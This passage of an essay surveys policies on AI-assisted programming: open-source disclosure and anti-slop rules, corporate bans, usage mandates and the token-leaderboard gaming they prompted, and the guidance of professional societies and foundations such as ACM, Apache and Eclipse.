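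The categories changed as well. In the first study, 51% of policies "welcomed" AI, 27% permitted it and 22% "discouraged" it. In the second, only 7.1% "encouraged" it. Maintainers are unlikely to have changed their minds that much in a few months, so most of the drop must come from the definitions. Definitions also matter at the other end of the scale. The first study put Mastodon, a social network, in the discouraging group because its maintainers wrote that they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. A policy like that could count as permissive when the category is "forbidden" instead of "discouraged". To measure a trend, researchers would have to apply one set of definitions to the same projects at two dates.

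### Why maintainers want people to write their own messages

Maintainers are stricter about AI-written messages than about AI-written code. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% forbid AI for communication and 13.9% permit it. The maintainers of Vector, a tool for moving data between systems, encourage contributors to use AI tools but tell them to "keep conversations human".

A reviewer can test code no matter who wrote it, but she reads the description and asks questions partly to find out whether the author understands the change. If he has a model answer her questions, the answers don't show whether he understands it. LLVM therefore strongly recommends that contributors write their own descriptions. PROJ adds that models tend to write too much. Yang and colleagues quote a complaint from the maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, that generated descriptions restate the code changes,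 which reviewers can already see.

Some maintainers also resent putting effort into a conversation when the other person does not. On a forum, zachdaniel, who created the Ash programming framework, announced a policy that includes the line "If we want to talk to an AI, we will ask them ourselves."

These rules could exclude people who don't write English well, so LLVM and PROJ allow AI for translation. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared set of browser tests, lets contributors include AI-generated text in discussions if they label it and separate it from their own words.

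### Disclosure rules that contradict one another

Of the 281 policies, 48.8% require disclosure of AI use, 4.6% say it is not required, and the rest give no guidance. ClickHouse, a database project, does not require disclosure because its maintainers regard AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard.

Projects that want disclosure differ on where it should go and what it should include. The pull request description accounts for 68 of the 105 locations listed in the policies, and the commit message for 28. Some projects ask for the tool's name, some for an account of how the contributor used it, and a few for the model version.

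A contributor can break one project's rule by following another's. Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" line to each commit by default. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts that line as disclosure. RustPython forbids it and requires an "Assisted-by" line. The maintainers of psf/requests, a widely used Python library, tell contributors to remove any AI co-author line and "take full ownership of every line". Another Python project, python-attrs, has the same rule, and its *AI POLICY* says that maintainers will close any pull request that lists an AI product as co-author because they "cannot risk the copyright status of this project". But removing the line does not change who wrote the code, so any copyright problem would remain and there would be less evidence of it.

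Many policies require disclosure only when AI use is "significant" or "substantial", without defining either word. The developers of the game engine Godot are more precise and presume that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. The maintainers of Kornia, a computer vision library, require contributors to label their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated. Because even human-written work needs a label, maintainers can see when one is missing, as they could with the "Not-assisted-by" tag that Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested to kernel developers. Kornia's maintainers admit that the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated is fuzzy and say they will not punish people for choosing the wrong label.

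### Ten measures against AI slop

Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against AI slop, of ten types:

| Countermeasure | Times found | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | rqlite's maintainers may do so without comment |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | oxc bans people who repeatedly submit slop |
| Refuse autonomous agents | 26 | Zed does not accept their contributions |
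| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | Mypy closes newcomers' pull requests if AI wrote most of the code |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | Docusaurus wants significant changes agreed in advance |
| Give instructions to agents | 4 | llama.cpp tells autonomous agents to stop and stay away |
| Label the pull request | 4 | Vitest uses "maybe automated", then closes it after three days unless a person replies |
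| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | Kilo Code allows three at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests from outsiders | 3 | PocketBase did so temporarily |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | Ghostty keeps a list |

Closing pull requests makes up 48.4% of the countermeasures, but at most a third of the 281 policies provide for it. A maintainer can close a pull request or ban its author only after looking at the submission long enough to recognize it as slop. Limits on who may submit, and how much, save more of maintainers' time but also keep out people who would have done good work.

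These limits affect newcomers most. Under Ghostty's *AI POLICY*, outside contributors must disclose all AI use and understand all the code they submit, while its maintainers are exempt because they have "proven themselves trustworthy". They block everyone on their denouncement list from contributing again, and invite other projects to use the list. Bicchieri counted blacklisting among the informal penalties at work, and Ghostty has made it a written rule. A contributor who is added to the list by mistake could be shut out of projects whose maintainers have never seen her code.

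### How often the rules change

To see how policies change, Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted solely to AI policy, drawn from the 10,000 most popular repositories. Eight files dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026, yet maintainers had already revised about half of them. The DebOps project drafted its *LLM-Generated Contributions Policy* (2026) in July, put it into force on 1 September and changed it again on 17 September.

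These dates make the rules look newer than they are, because some maintainers already had rules in a general guide. One of the recorded changes moved an existing policy into its own file. In Yang and colleagues' sample, which they examined in February 2026, the median policy dated from November 2025.

The revisions to existing files are better evidence of how policies are changing than the two ban rates, though there are few of them. Of 196 commits, 31 had messages that clearly explained the change. Of those, eight concerned quality controls, seven disclosure and five human accountability, while three restricted AI use further. At least one project loosened its rules. NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, dropped its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents.

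### What written rules cannot show about compliance

None of these collections measures how many contributors comply, but the rules seem to have some effect. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich studied 385 policies and found that disclosure increased after projects adopted them, according to Hora and colleagues. SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* reports that about half of Ghostty's pull requests carried a disclosure within weeks of the rule taking effect, though nobody knows how many of the rest also involved AI.

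Raskin and colleagues looked at 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop between July 2024 and July 2026. Contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of them. This is weak evidence about contributors in general, because careless people are probably less likely to disclose, not all of the projects required disclosure, and 42% of the cases came from two repositories. The researchers found pull requests marked as slop in only 76 of 10,000 repositories, but maintainers elsewhere may be closing slop without calling it that.

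Developers can leave AI use undisclosed without meaning to hide it. AI wrote all 2,778 commits in the project behind *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which produced a computer-checked mathematical proof. Only 28.4% of them carried any mark of AI use, because the early agents committed under the default identity on a developer's computer. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex does not sign its commits, and fewer than 2% of them carry any marker.

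Software cannot reliably detect undisclosed AI work. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the agents' signatures from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained programs to tell which commits were whose. When the best program attributed a commit to an agent, it was right only a third of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers had to count unsigned commits as human, and some of the apparent mistakes may have been undisclosed AI work. But a maintainer who relied on such a program would probably accuse many honest contributors.

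Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, nevertheless rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed AI use. Such suspicions can be hard to confirm or rule out. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion, and nothing in the commits could show who was right.

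## Company policies: from restriction to requirement

Employers have much more say in how programmers work than open-source maintainers, who can refuse a patch but have little control over how its author works. Employers choose and pay for the tools, can usually see how much each person uses them, and can dismiss people who ignore instructions. In 2023 several large employers used these powers to keep outside AI tools away from their code. By 2025 others were ordering programmers to use such tools, and in 2026 some of those companies began to limit what their staff spent on them.

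### The restrictions of 2023

In the spring of 2023, Samsung found three cases in which engineers in its chip division had put confidential company information into ChatGPT, as Jo (2023) reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*. The material included source code. By early May, the company had banned ChatGPT and similar tools on its computers, tablets and phones. It warned in a memo that misuse could lead to "termination", as Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*.

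Samsung mainly feared losing control of its data. According to The Japan Times (2023), the company argued in the memo that these services stored employees' input on outside servers, where Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete it, and that other users might see it. In an internal survey the month before, 65% of respondents called the tools a security risk.

Apple restricted ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot for some of its staff later in May, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Fortune (2023). Copilot was harder to use safely than ChatGPT. Samsung's engineers had pasted code into ChatGPT, but Copilot has to send the code around the cursor to a remote server to suggest the next line, so even using it as intended sends out company code all day.

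Some Wall Street banks, including Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, had acted even earlier, in February (Carrier Management, 2023). Banks have to keep records of their business communications, and nobody was recording chatbot conversations. In September 2022, US regulators had fined a group of financial firms about $1.8 billion because their staff did business over private messaging apps, which also went unrecorded.

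The fear of leaks had some basis. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, according to IT Pro's *Apple staff restricted from using ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot*. Copilot also raised fears that it might reproduce GPL code, which could expose the company to a lawsuit, or suggest insecure code, but these feature less in reports on the bans. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot on tasks chosen for their security risks and found that about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable, though the model they tested is now several generations old.

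Samsung and Apple both began building their own AI tools while restricting other companies' tools, and Samsung's were partly for software development. So they objected to sending their code to another company, not to letting AI write it. Gentoo's and Zig's developers objected to AI-written contributions themselves, so better terms from an AI company would not have resolved their objection. AI companies could address Samsung's and Apple's concern with better terms, which they soon offered.

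### What a contract could fix

In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training its models on data that businesses sent through its API, unless they opted in. ChatGPT Enterprise, launched that August, came with a similar promise, and GitHub sold a business version of Copilot that did not keep customers' code. These terms addressed the fear that a model might learn one company's code and repeat it to a competitor. But customers still had to send their code to someone else's servers and trust the supplier to keep its word.

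A company could go further by deploying a model privately. It could run the model under its own account with a cloud provider, with its own access controls, or put an openly available model on its own machines. In November 2023, Samsung presented its own model, Gauss, and a coding assistant based on it.

AI companies responded to the licence problem by offering indemnities, which are promises to pay a customer's legal costs and damages if somebody sues. Microsoft announced one in September 2023 for its Copilot products, including GitHub's, and Google and OpenAI followed that autumn. Microsoft's applied only if the customer left the built-in safeguards on. For GitHub Copilot, the required safeguard was the filter that blocks suggestions matching public code, which also made a lawsuit less likely.

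An indemnity covers the cost of a dispute, but the customer may still have to remove the disputed code from its product. Nor can an indemnity give the customer copyright in code that no human wrote. It also protects only the customer. If a programmer at an indemnified company sends AI-written code to QEMU, QEMU's maintainers can't claim under the indemnity because they have no contract with the AI company. This may be one reason why corporate lawyers became less worried about licences while QEMU and NetBSD kept their bans.

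No contract dealt with insecure code. Employers relied on tests and code review to catch it, as they did for code written by hand, and a few added stricter review after outages.

Better terms were enough for many employers. By the end of 2023, Citigroup was planning to give AI tools to most of its roughly 40,000 programmers. But some doubts about data remained. In July 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies using AI hand over their proprietary data in addition to paying for the service. O'Brien (2026) points out in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* that Nadella was promoting Microsoft's own approach at the time.

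### Shopify's memo and Coinbase's dismissals

Some employers paid for approved tools and then found that their staff were slow to use them. These employers responded with AI mandates, which require staff to use AI tools and are often tied to targets or performance reviews.

The best-known mandate was a memo by Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, titled *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*. He sent it to staff in March 2025 and published it in April because, he wrote, it "was in the process of being leaked". Lütke expected everyone at the company to use AI effectively. Fortune (2025) reported that teams that wanted more staff or resources first had to "demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". Lütke also added questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews.

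Shopify's managers could enforce the hiring rule without counting anything, because a team had to make its case before it got the money. The peer reviews also gave colleagues a role in enforcement. In Bicchieri's terms, a programmer at Shopify now had grounds to believe that the people around her expected her to use AI and might mark her down if she didn't. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* approved of the memo's emphasis on sharing what people learned, but advised other employers to be "judicious, not reflexive".

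Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, personally enforced his mandate that engineers adopt AI coding tools. Coinbase had bought licences for Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, for every engineer, but colleagues told him it would take months to get even half of them using the tools. According to *Coinbase CEO explains why he fired engineers who didn't try AI immediately*, Armstrong then posted an order in the main engineering chat channel, with a deadline of the end of the week: "We need you to all learn it and at least onboard." That Saturday he met those who had not complied, as Shibu (2025) recounts in *Coinbase's CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn't Adopt AI Tools*. Some had just come back from a trip, but others had no good reason, "and they got fired", he said on a podcast that August.

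He had only required engineers to set up the tools, not yet to use them every day. The penalty was for ignoring an instruction, not for writing poor code. But Coinbase also wanted AI to generate 50% of its new code by the end of September 2025, up from 33% in August.

### AI use in performance reviews

In June 2025 Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer tools division, told managers that using AI was "no longer optional". She told them to include it in their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact", and Microsoft was considering a formal measure for the following year, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Her division's products included coding tools, so she was partly asking staff to use Microsoft's own software.

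Meta went further that November, when its head of people, Janelle Gale, announced that performance reviews would assess employees' "AI-driven impact" from 2026 and called this a "core expectation", according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). By February 2026 managers were applying the rule, which affected promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*.

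Meta also collected figures on AI use, although the word "impact" suggests results. Its performance system tracked token consumption and AI-assisted coding among hundreds of measures, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，"刷Token"行为被明确否定*, a Chinese report based on reporting by the technology news site The Information. A token is a piece of text that a model reads or writes, about three quarters of a word on average, and AI companies often charge by the token.

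How much these figures counted is in dispute. In July 2026, about two dozen employees whom Meta had laid off in May sued the company. They said that heavier users had received labels such as "AI Native", and that people on medical or family leave had lost out because they could not build up usage while away. Meta denies the allegations and says it never used the labels in performance reviews. Whatever the court decides, any usage count also depends on how many days a person was at work.

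### Leaderboards and invented work

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some staff used MeshClaw, an in-house agent platform, to run unnecessary tasks and raise their totals. People in the industry called this "tokenmaxxing". One employee told the Financial Times that there was "so much pressure to use these tools", and another complained of "perverse incentives".

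Amazon had told staff that the figures would not count in their evaluations, but several believed that managers looked at them anyway, Tom's Hardware reports. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, one employee deliberately climbed the rankings after being told in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. They called automating the prompts "the most fun I've had at work".

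On 29 May 2026 Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked people by their activity on its Kiro coding platform. Amazon said KiroRank had achieved its purpose of encouraging AI use, but employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, seemed to confirm part of this. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, he asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and acknowledged that the ranking had created extra costs. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that employees had built KiroRank, it was still a test version and only some staff used it.

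Meta's "Claudeonomics" leaderboard was also created by an employee, so managers did not impose all of these contests. It ranked about 85,000 workers and recorded the use of more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days (Roytburg, 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*). That is an average of about 700 million tokens per worker, or some 530 million words, which would take one person about four years of nonstop reading. Most of those tokens presumably came from agents rereading the same files. Meta took the leaderboard down after The Information reported on it. Salesforce, a business software company, also had a leaderboard, and an employee told 404 Media that people paid attention to it.

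These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous employees, so they show that gaming happened but not how much of the usage was due to it.

### Why counting use distorts it

Token counts are easy to collect, but a programmer can use many tokens without achieving much. Suppose two programmers have to fix the same bug. One finds the faulty function, points the agent to it and supplies a failing test. The other types "fix the login problem" and leaves the agent to read the whole project, try several wrong fixes and start again. They end up with the same repair, but the second programmer may have used twenty times as many tokens, which makes her look like the more advanced user on a leaderboard.

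Accepted lines, another common measure, have a similar flaw. A tool can count a line as accepted even if the programmer deletes it a minute later. She can raise her total by accepting every suggestion and tidying up afterwards, or by keeping a long solution where a short one would do. Sometimes the best change is to remove code, which adds nothing to her total. A target for AI's share of new code, like Coinbase's, also encourages programmers to have the tool write more than the job needs.

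The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to count, workers shift their effort towards it and away from the rest. Much of a programmer's work is hard to count, including careful review, help for colleagues and decisions not to build something. A programmer can also use an agent to raise her token count without doing any work.

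Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. "Keep doing it. No limit," he told Forbes. Even if that is true of his best engineer, a weaker engineer would not necessarily improve by spending as much. Bosworth apparently recognized this, because in an April 2026 memo he warned staff that token use was not a measure of impact.

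Gaming the leaderboards also distorts what employees believe about their colleagues' AI use, and on Bicchieri's account such beliefs help to sustain a norm. If some of the leaders are running pointless tasks, a programmer who sees the rankings will overestimate how much her colleagues rely on AI. The Linux kernel's disclosure tags made AI use look less common than it was, because many contributors left them off, so one programmer might have hidden her AI use from kernel reviewers while exaggerating it to her employer.

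### A company that halved its target

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, measured how much AI use was genuine under a mandate at a large Chinese medical-device company. The company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and research staff in March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. It then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

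After the mandate began, 31.2% of employees tried the assistant for the first time in April and another 9.1% in May. Including early users, about 55% had tried it after two months, so a large minority still had not. There was no comparison group, and some of the new users might have started anyway, but such a sudden rise is hard to explain without the mandate.

Those who did use the assistant mostly did what the rule required and stopped. About 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, and queries surged towards the end of each month. Using the full text of every query, the researchers classed 31% as either exact copies of an earlier query by the same person that month or unrelated to work. This probably understates the gaming, because a pointless question about work counted as genuine if it was asked only once.

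In July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100 after staff complained that 200 took too much time. It announced this in an informal memo, which some branches applied at once and others treated as a suggestion. Fifteen branches were still enforcing the old target in December. The researchers could therefore compare changes in the branches that had switched with changes over the same months in those that had not.

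The lower target cut use by 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline, while the change in genuine queries was too small to distinguish from chance. Sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see, sold 7% more.

The sales result is harder to accept than the rest. Even at two minutes each, 29 queries take about an hour a month, and an hour's extra work would not normally raise sales by 7%. Branches also chose when to switch, and the better-run ones may have read the memo sooner, although sales in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The finding about queries doesn't depend on the sales figures. It comes from a chat assistant at a medical device company, but there is little reason to expect programmers to game their usage less, since they can automate it.

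### Whether people need a push

Managers can cite the first part of that study, in which very few staff used the assistant when it was optional and many more did once the company required it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticized Amazon's leaderboards but accepted the case for some incentive. "Humans are rigid in how they do things," he told Fortune, and most won't try something new without one. AI tools also take time to learn. Linus Torvalds needed six months to get good results from his, so a programmer who gives up after a bad week may be making a reasonable decision on too little evidence. After the bans of 2023, an instruction to use AI also at least makes it clear to cautious staff that they are allowed to.

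Some employees hold back from using AI because, as Gong and colleagues note, they may fear that showing what it can do will put their own jobs at risk. A mandate does not remove that fear. Fortune (2026) reported that Coinbase laid off about 14% of its staff in May 2026, and that Armstrong remarked on how much faster engineers could now finish work with AI. This would have offered little reassurance even to engineers there who had adopted the tools promptly.

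Engineers who object to mandates argue that choosing how to do the work is part of the job. A programmer may write a two-line fix by hand because describing it to an agent would take longer. She may keep an agent away from the code that handles passwords because she would have to check every line anyway. In a usage count, both decisions look like reluctance. Counting usage can also weaken her responsibility for the result, because having to show that she uses AI gives her a reason to accept output she would otherwise reject. Lyude Paul thought a project's written limits could relieve this kind of pressure.

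Judgement can also be an excuse, because a programmer who has never learned to use an agent can't judge when one would help. A manager has to look at programmers' work to tell who never learned the tool and who knows it but chose not to use it. Usage dashboards were attractive partly because they spared managers that work.

The managers' argument therefore justifies an order to learn the tools, like the one at Coinbase, better than it justifies a permanent quota. Once people know what a tool can do, a quota mostly overrides their decisions about when to use it. Torvalds's argument that the choice of tools doesn't matter counts against mandates as much as against bans.

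News coverage is a poor guide to how common mandates are, because reporters concentrate on famous technology companies and leaked instructions. Some staff respond to mandates partly out of fear. McEachran (2026), in *Faking it*, reports research showing that some workers exaggerate their AI skills because they fear losing their jobs.

### The bill arrives

Few employers worried about pointless use while they paid a fixed price per person. By 2026 more of them were paying by the token, and agents use far more tokens than autocomplete or chat because they call a model repeatedly during a single task. According to 张 in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*, another Chinese report, Uber had spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that a senior Uber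 executive had just said AI was not producing clear productivity gains to match its cost.

Uber's cap comes to $18,000 a year for one tool. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had recently suggested that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, so Huang had a commercial interest in companies following his advice.

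One Microsoft employee reportedly spent $28,000 on AI in 28 days (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*). In August 2026, fourteen months after Liuson's email, the company introduced limits and told engineers that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for", a line that Moore (2026) used as a headline.

Citigroup had restricted ChatGPT in 2023 to protect its data. On 24 June 2026, it disabled several of the most expensive Claude and ChatGPT models because of their cost, according to *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026), a summary of reporting by 404 Media. The bank had just moved from a flat subscription to usage-based pricing. Staff could still use cheaper models, and they received emailed guidance on which to use for simple questions and which for system design decisions.

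Apple's position may have changed even more. In 2023 it told staff to avoid Copilot. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company cut some engineers' AI allowance from $300 a day to $200. The lower allowance would still be about $4,000 a month, but no second source confirms the figures.

According to a leaked memo, the consulting firm Accenture centrally funds $29 of Claude use per person per month and charges anything above that to a project. Responding to reports that it had set a limit, Accenture said this was one part of how it pays for AI and that staff had no firm monthly limit (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). Under such a system, a programmer who wants an expensive agent has to persuade a project manager that the work justifies the cost.

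Some companies saw no need to change their policies. Databricks, a data software company, still set no limit on engineers' AI budgets in June 2026. Aaron Levie, the head of the file-storage company Box, said Box had never had a leaderboard and so had never rewarded the wrong behaviour. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, plans to reserve heavy use for its most efficient engineers (The Information, *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*). This is more sensible than rewarding consumption, but engineers will have a reason to game the efficiency measure too.

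### Meta drops the count

On 1 September 2026 two Meta executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that the company "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). Managers were to look at the quality and speed of people's work and the difficulty of the problems they took on. New performance review guidance dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion and said that results "can be supported by AI or other means". Meta described this as a clarification, but some employees saw it as a change.

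Cost was probably one reason, as Meta had been tightening its spending on outside AI services since at least June. The lawsuit over its layoffs had also drawn attention to its usage figures. But the memo also reported that AI agents now assisted with 93% of Meta's code changes. When nearly every change involves an agent, managers no longer learn much about engineers by measuring whether they use one. Amazon had given a similar explanation for closing KiroRank. The 93% figure does not show how much the agents contributed to each change, or how many engineers would have chosen to use them without the earlier pressure.

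Meta did not ask engineers to use less AI. At about the same time, it was encouraging staff to try its own new agent, and those testing it said their token use was still climbing (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*).

Other employers include AI in their reviews but don't reward employees for using it more. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives them no credit for the time it saves, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026).

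## Statements by professional bodies, foundations and unions

Employers and open-source projects make rules for their own staff and code. Professional societies try to speak for the whole profession, mainly through codes of ethics that predate AI coding tools and never mention them. Foundations that host open-source projects have been more specific, because they have to decide what code they can safely distribute.

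### What the professional societies ask

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and practitioners, last revised its code of ethics three years before Copilot appeared. ACM (2018) calls the code "a contract among ourselves as professionals". Members are to do high-quality work, stay within their competence, accept review by others and credit the creators of what they use. A programmer who submits an agent's patch that she can't judge is therefore working outside her competence, whether or not the code mentions agents. The code offers less guidance on disclosure, because its rule on credit was written with human creators in mind. Linux kernel developers disagreed about whether to mention a model at all.

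ACM's later statements on AI mostly concern the duties of people other than programmers who use AI tools. In November 2022 its policy council published nine principles for algorithmic systems, the kind that governments and companies use to make decisions about people (ACM, 2022). Eight principles on generative AI followed on 27 June 2023 (ACM SIGAI, *GenAI*, 2023). The law firm Baker Botts summarized them in *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*: providers should assess the risks of their systems, lawmakers should update intellectual property law, and people should have more control over their personal data. The security principle mentions AI-generated code, but the list is aimed mainly at people who build, supply or regulate AI, not at programmers deciding whether to read code written by an agent.

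ACM issued a bulletin warning that vibe coding was making software less secure, according to Compare the Cloud's *Vibe coding is making developers faster*. The bulletin is part of a series whose primary goal, ACM says, is "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies". A manager could use it to argue for stricter review, but it doesn't require anyone to act.

ACM's firmest rule on AI-written code applies to research papers. Authors may use generative AI to create content, including code, but must fully disclose it in the paper, according to the authorship policy quoted on ACM RESPECT's conference page *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. The engineering society IEEE has a similar rule for its own publications. A programmer who leaves AI-written code undisclosed in a hospital's booking system breaks no such rule, because the societies control what they publish but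 not an employer's code.

The IEEE Computer Society and ACM also share a code of ethics for software engineers, which dates from the late 1990s. Under it, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. This standard predates coding agents but fits them well. It differs from the kernel's rule that a person must review all AI-generated code, because an engineer might meet it through thorough testing without reading every line. IEEE's best-known publication on AI, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), covers how to design autonomous systems, not how to program with them.

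The British Computer Society (BCS), the United Kingdom's chartered body for computing, makes members responsible for their own work and for that of colleagues they supervise. Although an AI agent is not a colleague, a member who must answer for a junior programmer's code arguably has at least as much responsibility for code from an agent she chose and instructed. In 2024 BCS called for people in high-stakes technology jobs, particularly in AI, to be registered professionals who meet independent standards. This would affect programmers mainly if employers or the government required registration.

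### What Apache asks a contributor to check

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts several hundred open-source projects, published rules on AI-generated code in June 2023 and has since made them stricter. The rules build on an agreement in which contributors promise that each contribution is their "original creation" and disclose any third-party material in it.

The August 2026 text of the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* requires anyone contributing AI-generated code to an Apache project to check the AI company's terms first. The terms must give the contributor enough rights in the output to license it to Apache, and must not restrict its use in ways that conflict with open-source principles. The contributor must also establish that the output contains nobody else's code, or that they have permission for any it does contain. If they later discover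 that it reproduced code under an incompatible licence, they must tell the foundation.

The foundation warns in *Checking a Generative AI Tool's Terms of Use (Draft)* that terms can differ between the free and paid versions of one product. Many coding tools also connect to another company's model, in which case the tool's own licence does not cover the output.

The second check may be impossible because many AI tools don't report whether their output resembles their training data, and scanners recognize only known open-source code. Apache concedes in its guidance that reasonable certainty "is not always achievable", but does not make clear what a contributor should do without it. QEMU's maintainers faced the same uncertainty and banned AI-generated code.

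She also has to promise that the function is her original creation. She can promise this fairly comfortably if she redesigned and rewrote much of it. If the agent wrote it from a one-line request, the promise looks doubtful, although Apache accepts code generated "in whole or in part" by AI. The contributor agreement has a separate route for submitting other people's work, but it requires complete details of the source, which a user of a language model generally can't provide.

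In 2023, the Apache Software Foundation suggested that the human-authored part of a work might "simply come from the prompt". By 2026 it told contributors that prompts alone are generally not enough and that they need to make meaningful changes. The US Copyright Office published a report on the question in January 2025. Meanwhile, agents were making it much more common for programmers to contribute code they had prompted for and checked but not written. Under a rule that a human must review everything, a person who reads and approves such code can take responsibility for it, but that probably doesn't make her its author, so the rule leaves the copyright question open.

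### The other foundations

The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* is shorter and contains much the same two checks. Contributors must also pass on the notices and licence terms of any third-party material. Otherwise, projects should review AI-generated code like any other code. Contributors don't have to disclose AI use, though individual projects may ask them to.

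The resemblance to Apache's rules is deliberate. In *ASF Legal Committee Issues Generative AI Guidance to Contributors*, Apache credited the Linux Foundation with encouraging the foundations to agree on broadly similar policies. This means a company that uses software from several foundations doesn't have to work out a different legal position for each.

The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts programming tools and other open-source software, has gone furthest in separating human from machine work. Its 2024 *Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage Guidelines for Eclipse Committers* suggested a comment such as "Some portions generated by Co-Pilot". In its current handbook, the Eclipse Foundation (2026) recommends naming the model in an "Assisted-by" tag. For largely AI-generated files, it offers a notice that puts the AI-written portions in the public domain, as far as the law allows, and outside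 the project's licence. LPAR feared that AI-written code would weaken the licence of Linux, and Eclipse accepts that loss for the portions its notice covers. But like the old kernel tag, the notice does not mark which lines a model wrote.

Eclipse also requires a person to review and approve every commit before it is merged, and sends any contribution of more than 1,000 lines to its intellectual property team, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. An agent can write in minutes an amount of code that might take a volunteer weeks, so the team may have far more to review.

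The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects such as Node.js, adopted its *Policy on Use of AI Coding Assistants* in March 2026. Contributors agree to the policy by submitting code. Its "Duty of Care" section makes the human responsible for review, licensing and the submission as a whole. Like the Linux kernel's rules, the policy bars AI tools from signing the Developer Certificate of Origin.

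The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack, revised its policy on 25 September 2026, after nearly three years of drafts. Contributors must disclose AI use that materially shaped their work, and reviewers may not reject work because of that disclosure. The rule for reviewers addresses the fear of a backlash that kernel developers discussed in Prague two weeks later. A reviewer who dislikes AI could still find another reason to reject a patch, but the author can cite the rule. OpenInfra refuses purely autonomous submissions unless a known person or team takes responsibility for the automated process.

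Foundations have borrowed practices from projects as well as guiding them. OpenInfra took the "Generated-By" label from Apache, but credits "Assisted-By" to OpenStack's Nova project, the Linux kernel, LLVM and others. Foundations differ on disclosure. OpenInfra requires it, Eclipse asks for a reasonable effort, Apache and OpenJS recommend it, and the Linux Foundation leaves it to projects. Apache's official guidance allows "Co-authored-by" for an AI tool, but an unofficial Apache draft, *Policy recommendations*, reserves that label for humans.

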